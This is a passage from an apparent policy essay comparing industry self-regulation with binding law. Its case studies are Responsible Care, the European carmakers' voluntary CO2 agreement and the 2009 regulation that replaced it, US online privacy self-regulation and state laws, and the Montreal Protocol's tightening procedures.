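The programme seems to have done better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied similar methods to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that joining reduced members' accidents. This may be because companies bear more of the cost of an accident than of routine pollution. Accidents in the US chemical industry cause losses of $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to the same researchers' presentation *Does industry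 self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A company that learns how to prevent accidents has good reason to do so even if nobody checks.

The association eventually tightened its rules. It told the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), that by October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent auditor. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

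That sequence gives some support to the case for starting with weak standards, since the voluntary standard gained outside checks about sixteen years after members ratified it. But the emissions data came from a legal reporting requirement, not from the programme. Without that requirement, King and Lenox would have had only the companies' own assessments. The pollution studies also stop before 2005, so their results apply to the version without certification.

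### Did the programme delay a stronger law?

Some critics believe Responsible Care was meant to forestall regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort with that aim. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, conceded that it might have started as a defence against new rules, but found its growth into a system with compulsory audits remarkable.

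Neither the motive nor the long wait for reform shows that the plan worked. TSCA had already gone thirteen years without reform when the association's members ratified Responsible Care. A year later, in 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require many chemical plants to match the pollution controls of the cleanest plants of their kind. States also passed hundreds of laws on chemicals while the programme was running. The asbestos ruling and Republican opposition can explain most of the delay in reforming TSCA, even if Responsible Care had no effect.

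The programme could still have made some legislators less willing to act. Experimenters can test whether news of voluntary action lowers people's support for a law, but they can't observe what US legislators would have done if the industry had made no promises.

A later voluntary scheme shows why the question is hard to settle even in principle. In 1998 EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups set up the High Production Volume Challenge, under which companies began providing basic safety data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals. This was many times the number EPA had required companies to test by legal order, so the scheme gave regulators information they would otherwise have lacked. It may also have made compulsory testing seem less urgent. The industry declined to test 300 of the chemicals on the original list. Even where the data pointed to a danger, EPA had to prove an unreasonable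 risk under the 1976 law before it could act.

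## European carmakers' voluntary carbon dioxide target

Europe's carmakers set themselves a target for pollution, which Responsible Care had not done. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), whose members included Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat and BMW, undertook to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it intended to legislate if they failed. The carmakers missed the target, and a binding law followed in 2009. This closely matches the sequence that advocates of starting with weak standards describe, although it took eleven years.

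### How the carmakers came to promise 140 grams

EU governments wanted a stricter target, and in 1996 their environment ministers set a goal of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted legal limits, and carmakers believed it favoured 90 grams.

In *Beyond Voluntary*, the historian Milor (2025) reconstructed the talks from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, because the public archives are still closed. The Commission's environment department wanted taxes or penalties, while its industry department preferred to bargain. In October 1996 the industry commissioner told ACEA that he would reconsider the 120-gram goal if the companies could show it was technically impossible.

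In 1997, ACEA first offered to cut emissions by 9.5%, to 155 grams by 2005. The Commission dismissed the offer as business as usual. It was also weaker than it looked, because ACEA had quoted its figure on the old laboratory test. A new test, in force since January 1997, raised measured emissions by about 9% without any change in what cars emitted on the road, so 155 grams on the old test was equivalent to 169 on the new one.

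The carmakers gave way after a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998. The Commission presented ideas for a law that included financial penalties and bans on selling some models, and made clear that it would accept nothing above 140 grams on the new test. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140. Milor concludes that the companies preferred the promise to a law because Parliament would probably have tightened any bill. The target was fairly demanding for its time, and the promise was weak mainly because nobody could enforce it.

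The promise was also collective, so no single company could break it. German makers of large cars feared that separate targets would mark them out as "black sheep", and makers of small cars refused to go below 140 grams to compensate for larger cars. Milor found that the companies had not divided up the work among themselves, though some officials assumed they had done so secretly.

### The threat and the monitoring

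*Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) stated that the European Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. The Commission would judge progress mainly against an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003.

ACEA described its commitment, which the Commission published in *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), as a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide for as long as the carmakers honoured it. The carmakers thus openly made avoiding new regulation a term of their offer, although the Commission kept its right to propose laws.

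The companies took the threat seriously. An internal PSA note from February 1999 warned that the legal texts were ready and could pass exceptionally quickly. In 2003 the EU did replace another of ACEA's voluntary agreements, on pedestrian safety, with a directive.

But the 2003 checkpoint was too easy. To reach the middle of the range, carmakers had to cut emissions by about 2.3 grams a year from 1995, and they would then have to cut 5.5 grams a year to reach 140 grams by 2008. ACEA argued that progress would start slowly because cleaner fuels and new engines would take time to reach the market. That was plausible, but it meant the industry could pass the checkpoint and still be on course to miss the 2008 target.

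The Commission and ACEA monitored the agreement jointly and agreed that official reports would not name individual companies. A PSA note called company-level figures "dangerous" because regulators might use them to set separate targets for each type of car, based on the best performer. The prospect of tighter standards can discourage companies from revealing what they can achieve, as well as from promising it.

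The EU also passed a law requiring member states to collect the official emissions figures of newly registered cars from 2000, so the Commission did not have to depend on the industry's data. When Parliament voted on this monitoring scheme in December 1999, it asked the Commission to give the carmakers' agreement a legal basis as soon as possible, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (1999).

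### Missing the target

The table compares the average for all new cars sold in the EU with a steady decline from 186 grams to 140. The European Environment Agency later compiled the averages. They include Japanese and Korean cars, whose makers had promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

| Year | Average (g/km) | Steady path to 140 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 186 |
| 2000 | 172 | 168 |
| 2001 | 170 | 165 |
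| 2002 | 167 | 161 |
| 2003 | 166 | 158 |
| 2004 | 163 | 154 |
| 2005 | 162 | 151 |
| 2006 | 161 | 147 |
| 2007 | 158 | 144 |
| 2008 | 154 | 140 |

In 2003 average emissions were within the estimated range, so the Commission had no clear ground for acting on its threat. Progress then slowed to one or two grams a year, although it needed to speed up. Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* reports that the Commission's 2007 policy review found the agreement had cut emissions but missed its target.

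Carmakers fell short partly because buyers moved to heavier and more powerful cars, which used up some of the gain from better engines. A company that resisted this trend would have lost profitable sales, while all its competitors would have shared the benefit to the collective average. Governments did little to change what people bought. The Commission's strategy had relied on both taxes and the carmakers' promise, but member states had already rejected its proposals for taxing carbon dioxide from cars in 1992 and 1995.

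### The law that replaced the promise

In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. Its stated reason was that new cars would not reach the governments' old goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The governments had kept that goal while the carmakers worked towards a laxer one, which gave the Commission a reason to act early.

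The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a fleet average of 130 grams. Other measures, such as biofuels, were supposed to supply the remaining 10. Each manufacturer got its own limit, which depended on the average mass (M) of its cars in kilograms:

limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

A company whose cars weighed 200 kilograms more than the reference figure of 1,372 could emit about 9 grams more per kilometre. The formula settled the dispute between makers of large and small cars that had nearly prevented the 1998 agreement. But it weakened the incentive to build lighter cars, because a company that cut 100 kilograms from its average car also lowered its limit by 4.6 grams.

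The law gave manufacturers time to adjust. Only 65% of a company's new cars counted towards its average in 2012, rising to 75% in 2013, 80% in 2014 and all of them from 2015. Cars that emitted less than 50 grams per kilometre at first counted as three and a half cars each, and small manufacturers could apply for easier targets.

The fines were substantial. For each car sold, a company paid €5 for the first gram over its limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every further gram. A manufacturer that sold a million cars in 2015 and exceeded its limit by 10 grams would have owed €710 million. From 2019, every gram over the limit cost €95. The Commission also had to publish each company's limit and average emissions every year, which ended the anonymity that carmakers had insisted on in 1998.

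The fleet average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and reached just under 120 in 2015. According to official figures, emissions fell about twice as fast in the eight years after 2007 as in the twelve years before.

### Tightening and then loosening

The 2009 law also set the next target, 95 grams from 2020. The European Union (2019) then replaced that law with a regulation requiring cuts of 15% by 2025 and 37.5% by 2030, compared with 2021. In 2023 the EU raised the 2030 figure to 55% and added a 100% cut by 2035, which would in effect end sales of new petrol and diesel cars.

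Since then the EU has been loosening its targets. In 2025 it let carmakers meet that year's target as an average over 2025 to 2027, so a company that missed it in 2025 could avoid a fine by doing better over the next two years. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target to 90%, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10%. In October 2026 Parliament's three main centrist groups agreed on 87.5%, Padeanu reports in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*.

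Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30. Its text would let manufacturers use credits for low-carbon European steel to cover up to another 7.5 percentage points (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). The full Parliament planned to vote in December (Durán, *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, 2026). On 7 December, Euronews reported new plans to scrap the duty to offset the last tenth (*EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push*, 2026). The 100% target remains law until the EU adopts an amendment.

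A binding law therefore did not ensure that the limits could only get stricter. The EU can weaken the law by the same procedure it used to strengthen it, and carmakers facing Chinese competition have persuaded governments to try. Still, a cut of 87.5% from 2021 levels would be far stricter than anything European politicians considered in 1998.

### An entrenched test

The promise and the 2009 law relied on the same laboratory test, which increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. Manufacturers had learned to prepare cars for the test and to fit technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

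Official emissions fell from 170 grams in 2001 to just under 120 in 2015, a cut of about 30%. With the estimated gap between test and road emissions added to each figure, emissions on the road fell from about 184 grams to 167, or 9%. Much of the gap's growth came after 2009, when carmakers had fines to avoid, so some of the law's apparent success over the voluntary agreement came from carmakers getting better at passing the test.

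The EU knew the test was a problem when it passed the law, which required the Commission to review the procedure by 2014 and make it reflect real emissions. A new test began to replace the old one only in 2017, and the EU did not base its targets on the new results until 2021. By then governments had also based car taxes and consumer labels on the old figures, so a new test meant recalculating all of them. Each additional use of the test made it harder to change, as in Arthur's model.

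When the test changed in 1997, politicians kept their goal of 120 grams, even though 120 on the new test was equivalent to about 109 on the old one. Keeping the number the same tightened the goal by 9%, apparently unintentionally.

### Did the promise cost a decade?

Critics of the agreement can point out that the Commission was already discussing a law with carmakers in February 1998, then waited nine years to announce one. Milor thinks the Commission would otherwise have put 140 grams per kilometre in a directive. Parliament might have lowered the figure, as it tightened rules on other car pollutants under the ordinary legislative process at about the same time. On this view, without the agreement there would have been a law in about 2000, and carmakers would have reached 140 grams by 2008 at the latest. In fact, they missed that figure by 14 grams in 2008, which adds about two tonnes of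 carbon dioxide for each new car driven 150,000 kilometres.

But a directive also needed the agreement of national governments, and those with large car industries would probably have resisted. Governments had twice refused to tax carbon dioxide from cars. Even in 2009, after the voluntary approach had been discredited, they agreed only to 130 grams by 2015. A law proposed in 2000 might have been just as gradual, or it might have stalled.

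Defenders of the agreement can reply that it made the 2009 law possible. According to its preamble, the law builds on "a well-established process of measuring and monitoring". The law also kept the agreement's use of a fleet average measured in grams per kilometre, and the missed target made it hard for carmakers to ask for another voluntary one. This defence holds only if governments would have rejected a binding limit in 1998 and would accept one only after a voluntary target had failed.

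The measurements are the weaker part of that defence, because they came from the monitoring law of 2000, which the EU could have passed without any promise from carmakers. The agreement itself contributed a public numerical target, so people could see if the industry missed it.

The promise probably delayed a law, but how long depends on what governments would have accepted in 1998. Historians cannot settle that until the public archives open. If the Commission had insisted on a 2003 checkpoint of 158 grams, the figure on a steady path to the target, carmakers would have missed it by 8 grams. The Commission could then have proposed a law in 2004, about three years earlier than it did, without needing any government to accept one in 1998.

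## Self-regulation of online privacy in the United States

The European Commission could propose a law itself when European carmakers missed their target, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no such power when American websites fell short on privacy. The FTC could punish a company that deceived its customers, but it could not make one adopt a privacy policy. In 2000 it asked Congress for a general law on online privacy, which Congress has still not passed.

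### What the FTC measured

The FTC began holding workshops on online privacy in 1995 and hoped that companies would regulate themselves. It judged them by four principles that governments had developed since the 1970s. A site should tell people what data it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of the data (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and keep it safe (security).

In March 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 commercial sites. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that at least 85% collected personal information. Only 14% of the general sample disclosed anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Sites for children were little better. Fewer than a tenth gave parents any control over the data, and one asked children whether their parents owned mutual funds.

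The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later. The agency recommended giving companies more time to regulate themselves on everyone else's data. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, told the industry to write its own guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*.

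A year later, an industry-funded survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that 66% of busy sites disclosed something about privacy, but only 10% touched on all four principles. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that self-regulation was still the "least intrusive and most efficient means" of protecting people, and praised the industry's "notable progress" (Pitofsky 1999). A majority of the commissioners voted to keep waiting.

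In its next survey, reported in *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC counted disclosures and also checked what they contained. The survey covered a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal identifying information | 97% | 99% |
| Disclosed something about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
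| Met all four principles at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

The rise in the share of sites that disclosed something, from 14% to 88%, overstates the progress. The 1998 figure came from a sample of all American commercial sites, while the 2000 sample included only sites with more than 39,000 visitors a month, as CBS News reported at the time.

The FTC concluded that other companies would not adopt the good practices of the leading ones, and that hardly any site had anyone checking its conduct. It voted three to two to ask Congress to make the four principles compulsory for consumer websites and let an agency write the detailed rules. Karnofsky later suggested a similar kind of statute for AI.

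Orson Swindle, one of the dissenters, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*. The other, Thomas Leary, wanted a narrower law on disclosure. In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he worried that people might think a site protected their privacy merely because it mentioned privacy. The advertising industry's reviewers later raised the same problem about the "Animal Care Certified" seal on eggs.

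### A new chairman drops the request

President George W. Bush made Timothy Muris chairman of the FTC in June 2001. That October, Muris (2001) said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". He promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by half and to create a national list of people telemarketers could not call.

Muris doubted that anyone knew how to write a good general privacy law. A 1999 statute had required banks to send customers privacy notices, and the banks sent out a great many that few people could understand. The FTC's advisers had failed to agree on how people's rights of access to their data should work. He also saw little sense in regulating websites but not the companies that collected the same data offline, and he wanted better figures on costs now that the internet was growing more slowly.

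Muris also praised the industry's response. He said that only 2% of sites had "some form of privacy notices" in 1998, while virtually all of the most popular ones had them by 2000. But the 2% was the share of ordinary sites with a comprehensive policy, so he was comparing it with a looser measure of only the largest sites.

Another commissioner, Sheila Anthony, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001) that he had not made the case for dropping the request, because the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. According to InternetNews' *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda*, privacy advocates also saw a weakness in his enforcement plan, because the FTC could hold companies to their privacy policies but no federal law required them to have one. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

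### Opt-out cookies and Do Not Track

By the late 1990s, advertising companies such as DoubleClick were tracking people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them. Several of these companies formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and wrote rules for themselves. *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (Swindle, 2000) describes a November 1999 workshop at which the FTC and the Commerce Department examined the industry's efforts. In July 2000 the FTC endorsed the NAI's rules but still wanted a law, because companies outside the NAI could ignore the rules.

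NAI members let people opt out of targeted advertising and recorded the choice in a cookie, a small file stored in the person's browser. People who regularly deleted their cookies to protect their privacy therefore deleted the opt-out too. The NAI soon shrank to a handful of members as some companies closed in the dot-com crash and others left.

Do Not Track was a simpler scheme in which a browser would send every site a signal that its user did not want to be tracked. FTC staff backed it in 2010, the main browsers began to offer it, and in February 2012 an alliance of advertising groups promised at the White House to honour the signal. But privacy groups and advertisers never agreed on what the signal meant. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it and only stop using it to target advertisements. When Microsoft decided to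 turn the signal on by default, advertisers said it no longer reflected a user's choice and refused to honour it. The advertising alliance left the negotiations in 2013, and the group writing the technical standard closed in 2019.

A similar browser signal, called Global Privacy Control, worked better once it had legal force. California's rules require companies to treat it as a request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. The voluntary work on Do Not Track was of some use to later regulators because it had shown that such a signal was technically possible.

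### Were sites with a TRUSTe seal more trustworthy?

TRUSTe, founded in 1997, was the best known of the organisations that sold privacy seals to websites. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy permitted. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue when it refused an applicant.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal reliably indicated how a site behaved. He checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address into each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

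Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. He argued that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking safe and that TRUSTe did little to keep them out. King and Lenox had found a similar pattern among the companies that joined Responsible Care.

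TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its list of certified sites also appears to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and judged each site by its recent behaviour.

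TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected to the method and said that many of the worst sites were no longer on its list (Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006)). The objection to the method has some force, because TRUSTe's privacy seal set no limits on spyware or the volume of email, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it claimed to make.

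A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau had stricter rules, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That was a lower share than among other sites, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. Like the stricter egg labels, the seal stayed uncommon. The bureau had issued only 631 when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### The industry outgrows the regulator

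American companies spent $267 million on internet advertising in 1996 and $4.6 billion in 1999, according to figures the FTC cited. Annual spending dipped during the dot-com crash but passed $100 billion in 2018. Google's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $5 million in 2010 to more than $21 million in 2018. Facebook's rose from about $350,000 to nearly $13 million over the same period.

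The FTC did not grow to match the industry. In 2019 it told Congress that it had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security. That year it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The fine was by far the FTC's largest privacy penalty, but it equaled only about a month of Facebook's revenue. The political economist Steven Callander has modelled this kind of race between an industry and its regulator.

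### California and the states that followed

The country's first general privacy law came from California, where reformers could again go directly to voters. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million to put a privacy measure on the 2018 ballot. Companies preferred an ordinary statute because legislators find it hard to amend laws that voters have passed. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a law he could accept. It did so unanimously in June 2018, a week after the bill appeared. The law let Californians see and delete their data and stop its sale, but they could sue only over data breaches.

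Two years later Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. Legislators can amend the measure by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, whereas the European Union's carbon dioxide limits had no such safeguard against being weakened.

Most other states copied a weaker law that Virginia passed in 2021. It lets people opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data but does not let them sue. Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the original bill. By summer 2026, 24 states had general privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year (Byte Back, 2026). The four new ones, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, all broadly follow Virginia's approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). This is a kind of anchoring, since copying a neighbour's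 law saves work for legislators and for companies that operate in both states.

Some states have gone beyond Virginia's original law. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, and Virginia is among five states that have recently added restrictions to their laws. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) finds that Republican-led states are keeping Virginia's structure but easing its requirements, while Democratic-led states are tightening theirs. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and let people sue in some cases (WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026)). The state senate has passed its own version, and ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* accuses large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the final text.

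### The federal bills

California's privacy law changed what the industry wanted from Congress. In September 2018, executives from Google, Amazon, Apple and other companies told a Senate committee that they would support a federal privacy law if it overrode state laws. Egg producers and chemical manufacturers had also asked for federal laws that would override state rules in their own industries.

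Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the data companies could collect, and a House committee approved it 53 to 2. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws, with some exceptions. Californians, including then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected, and the full House never voted on it. A second bill from leaders of both parties, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, would have gone further in overriding state laws. It failed after House Republican leaders opposed it.

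The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill from April 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and companies would need consent to process sensitive data. They could otherwise collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. The bill would also override every state law related to its provisions. At a hearing in June, Democrats objected that Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data and that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)). Hawaii has no general privacy law, but its consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would stop the state from later passing a strong law of its own (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026)).

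By September the chance of a general federal privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small", according to a privacy expert quoted in Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026). A narrower bill on children's online safety had better prospects after members of both parties agreed in June to add privacy provisions (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). Congress is having a similar argument over state AI laws.

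### Why there is still no general law

Self-regulation probably forestalled a law in the early years. According to Edelman, companies set up TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. The FTC twice cited the industry's progress as a reason to wait. When it recommended legislation in 2000, trade groups used the better numbers in its own survey to argue that a law was unnecessary (ClickZ's *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation*). Muris then made much the same argument.

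In a poll the FTC cited in 2000, 82% of people in online households wanted the government to regulate how companies used personal information. So if self-regulation delayed a law, it did so mainly by giving officials a reason to wait. Their hesitation seems to have mattered, because Congress passed the children's law within months of the FTC asking for it. But few legislators want to vote against protecting children, and a general law would have faced much more opposition. It was already unclear in May 2000 whether Congress was serious about passing one.

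The attacks of September 2001 are another possible cause, since they made security more urgent than privacy and gave the government its own reasons to want companies' data. Muris spoke three weeks after the attacks, when most people following the debate still expected Congress to vote on a privacy law, probably in 2002 (eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*). But he had already been working on his plan for four months, and none of the reasons he gave for dropping the request concerned security. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a general online privacy bill in May 2002, and in 2003 Congress passed laws on junk email and telemarketing. The attacks may have drawn attention away from the bill for a year or two, but they cannot explain why Congress passed no general privacy law in the two decades that followed.

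Partisan deadlock explains more of the recent failures than the early ones. Each party has controlled the White House and both chambers more than once since 2001 without passing a comprehensive privacy law, although most bills also need some minority votes in the Senate. The parties do not always disagree about privacy. Alabama's Republican legislature passed its law with no votes against (DLA Piper (2026)), and the 2022 federal bill had support from both parties. They disagree mainly over whether a federal law should allow states to pass stricter ones and whether people should be able to sue over violations.

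The industry would almost certainly have become rich and powerful even under a modest privacy law. The European Union had a binding directive on data protection from 1995, and Google and Facebook came to dominate advertising there too. The EU still replaced the directive with a much stricter regulation in 2016, despite heavy lobbying. The comparison is loose because European and American politics differ, but it suggests that a government can tighten an existing law even when a wealthy industry opposes it. American reformers were instead trying to pass a first general privacy law over the opposition of companies that had grown up without one.

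An early federal law might also have been worse for privacy in the long run. The bill that the Senate committee approved in 2002 would have overridden state laws on internet privacy, which could have blocked much of what California did in 2018. Congress did something similar with junk email. In 2003 California banned marketing emails unless the recipient had agreed to them. Before the ban took effect, Congress overrode it with a weaker national law that let companies email anyone who had not opted out.

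## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The governments that joined it had agreed in advance on how they would tighten it, whereas Congress could ignore the FTC's request for a privacy law indefinitely. In 1987 the treaty's first members promised to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 the richer members had agreed to stop using them by 1996.

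The Montreal Protocol is the strongest historical case for starting weak and tightening later. Unlike the egg producers' cage rules or Responsible Care, it was binding from the start and required much more than chemical companies were already doing. It was weak only compared with what the ozone layer needed. Its history is better evidence about modest laws than about voluntary promises, because governments that found the limits expensive still had to obey them and could not opt out of individual clauses, whereas a company can quietly rewrite its own policy.

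### From a framework to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. The United States banned them as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD, but other uses continued.

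International action began in 1985, when 26 countries signed the Vienna Convention. The treaty set no targets, but it committed its signatories to research, sharing information and unspecified "appropriate measures", and provided a framework for later agreements. Shortly afterwards, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

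The original protocol froze CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and then cut it in two steps (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). For halons, which firefighters used in extinguishers, it only set a freeze. Members tightened both limits at meetings in London and Copenhagen. The table shows the cuts for richer countries, compared with 1986. The London figures come from the UN Environment Programme's *Annex I* (1990), and the Copenhagen figures come from the amended text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

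| Meeting | CFCs | Halons | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 | |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 50% from 1995, 100% from 2000 | More CFCs and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% from 1994 | HCFCs and methyl bromide |

HCFCs were substitutes for CFCs. They do 88 to 98% less damage to ozone than the same amount of a common CFC, so members first treated them as a temporary solution. In 2007 they brought forward the end of nearly all HCFC production to 2020 in richer countries and 2030 in poorer ones. HFCs, another family of substitutes, do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali agreed to limit them, and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* puts the expected reduction at more than 80% of projected production and consumption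 over thirty years.

### What the 1987 terms would have achieved

The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 terms would have considerably slowed the rise in the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone, but not reversed it, according to projections in *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Without any treaty, and with emissions growing at 3% a year, the total would have reached nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s. The London terms would not have produced a long-term decline either. The projections show one only from the Copenhagen terms onwards.

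Halving emissions was not enough because CFCs take decades to break down. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a chemical, 1% of it breaks down each year, and factories emit 4 units a year. The total is growing by 3 units a year. If factories halve their emissions to 2 units, the total still grows by 1 unit in the first year and keeps growing until it reaches 200, where breakdown matches emissions. The 1987 terms also left out several damaging chemicals and gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply.

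The amount of chlorine and bromine peaked in 1998, and NOAA expects it to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Emissions of the controlled chemicals fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. The decline has been slower than scientists projected in 2007, mainly because of leaks from old equipment and emissions from making other chemicals. Unreported emissions of one CFC also contributed a little.

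The 1987 treaty was therefore inadequate, but rejecting it for that reason would have been a mistake unless a stronger treaty was available. American negotiators had wanted eventual cuts of about 95%, while the European Community had preferred a cap on production. The treaty could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so holding out for the American figure would have risked having no treaty.

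### How members could tighten it

The Protocol required members to review its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, so nobody had to win a political fight to reopen the question. Before each review, panels of experts had to report on the science, the available technology and the costs. In London, members also committed to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" the cuts. This clause settled the direction of the next review in advance, whereas the expiry date on the EPA's power to charge fees gave opponents of the US chemicals law a chance to weaken it.

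Members could also act quickly on what the experts found. If the treaty already covered a chemical, they could change its limits through a procedure called an adjustment. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of the members voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of all members' consumption. National parliaments did not have to ratify the decision. It bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after formal notice.

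Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The London meeting used both procedures, so it offers a rough comparison. The adjustments adopted there on 29 June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in 1992. The adjustments from the Copenhagen meeting took effect in 1993 and the amendment in 1994, according to UNEP.

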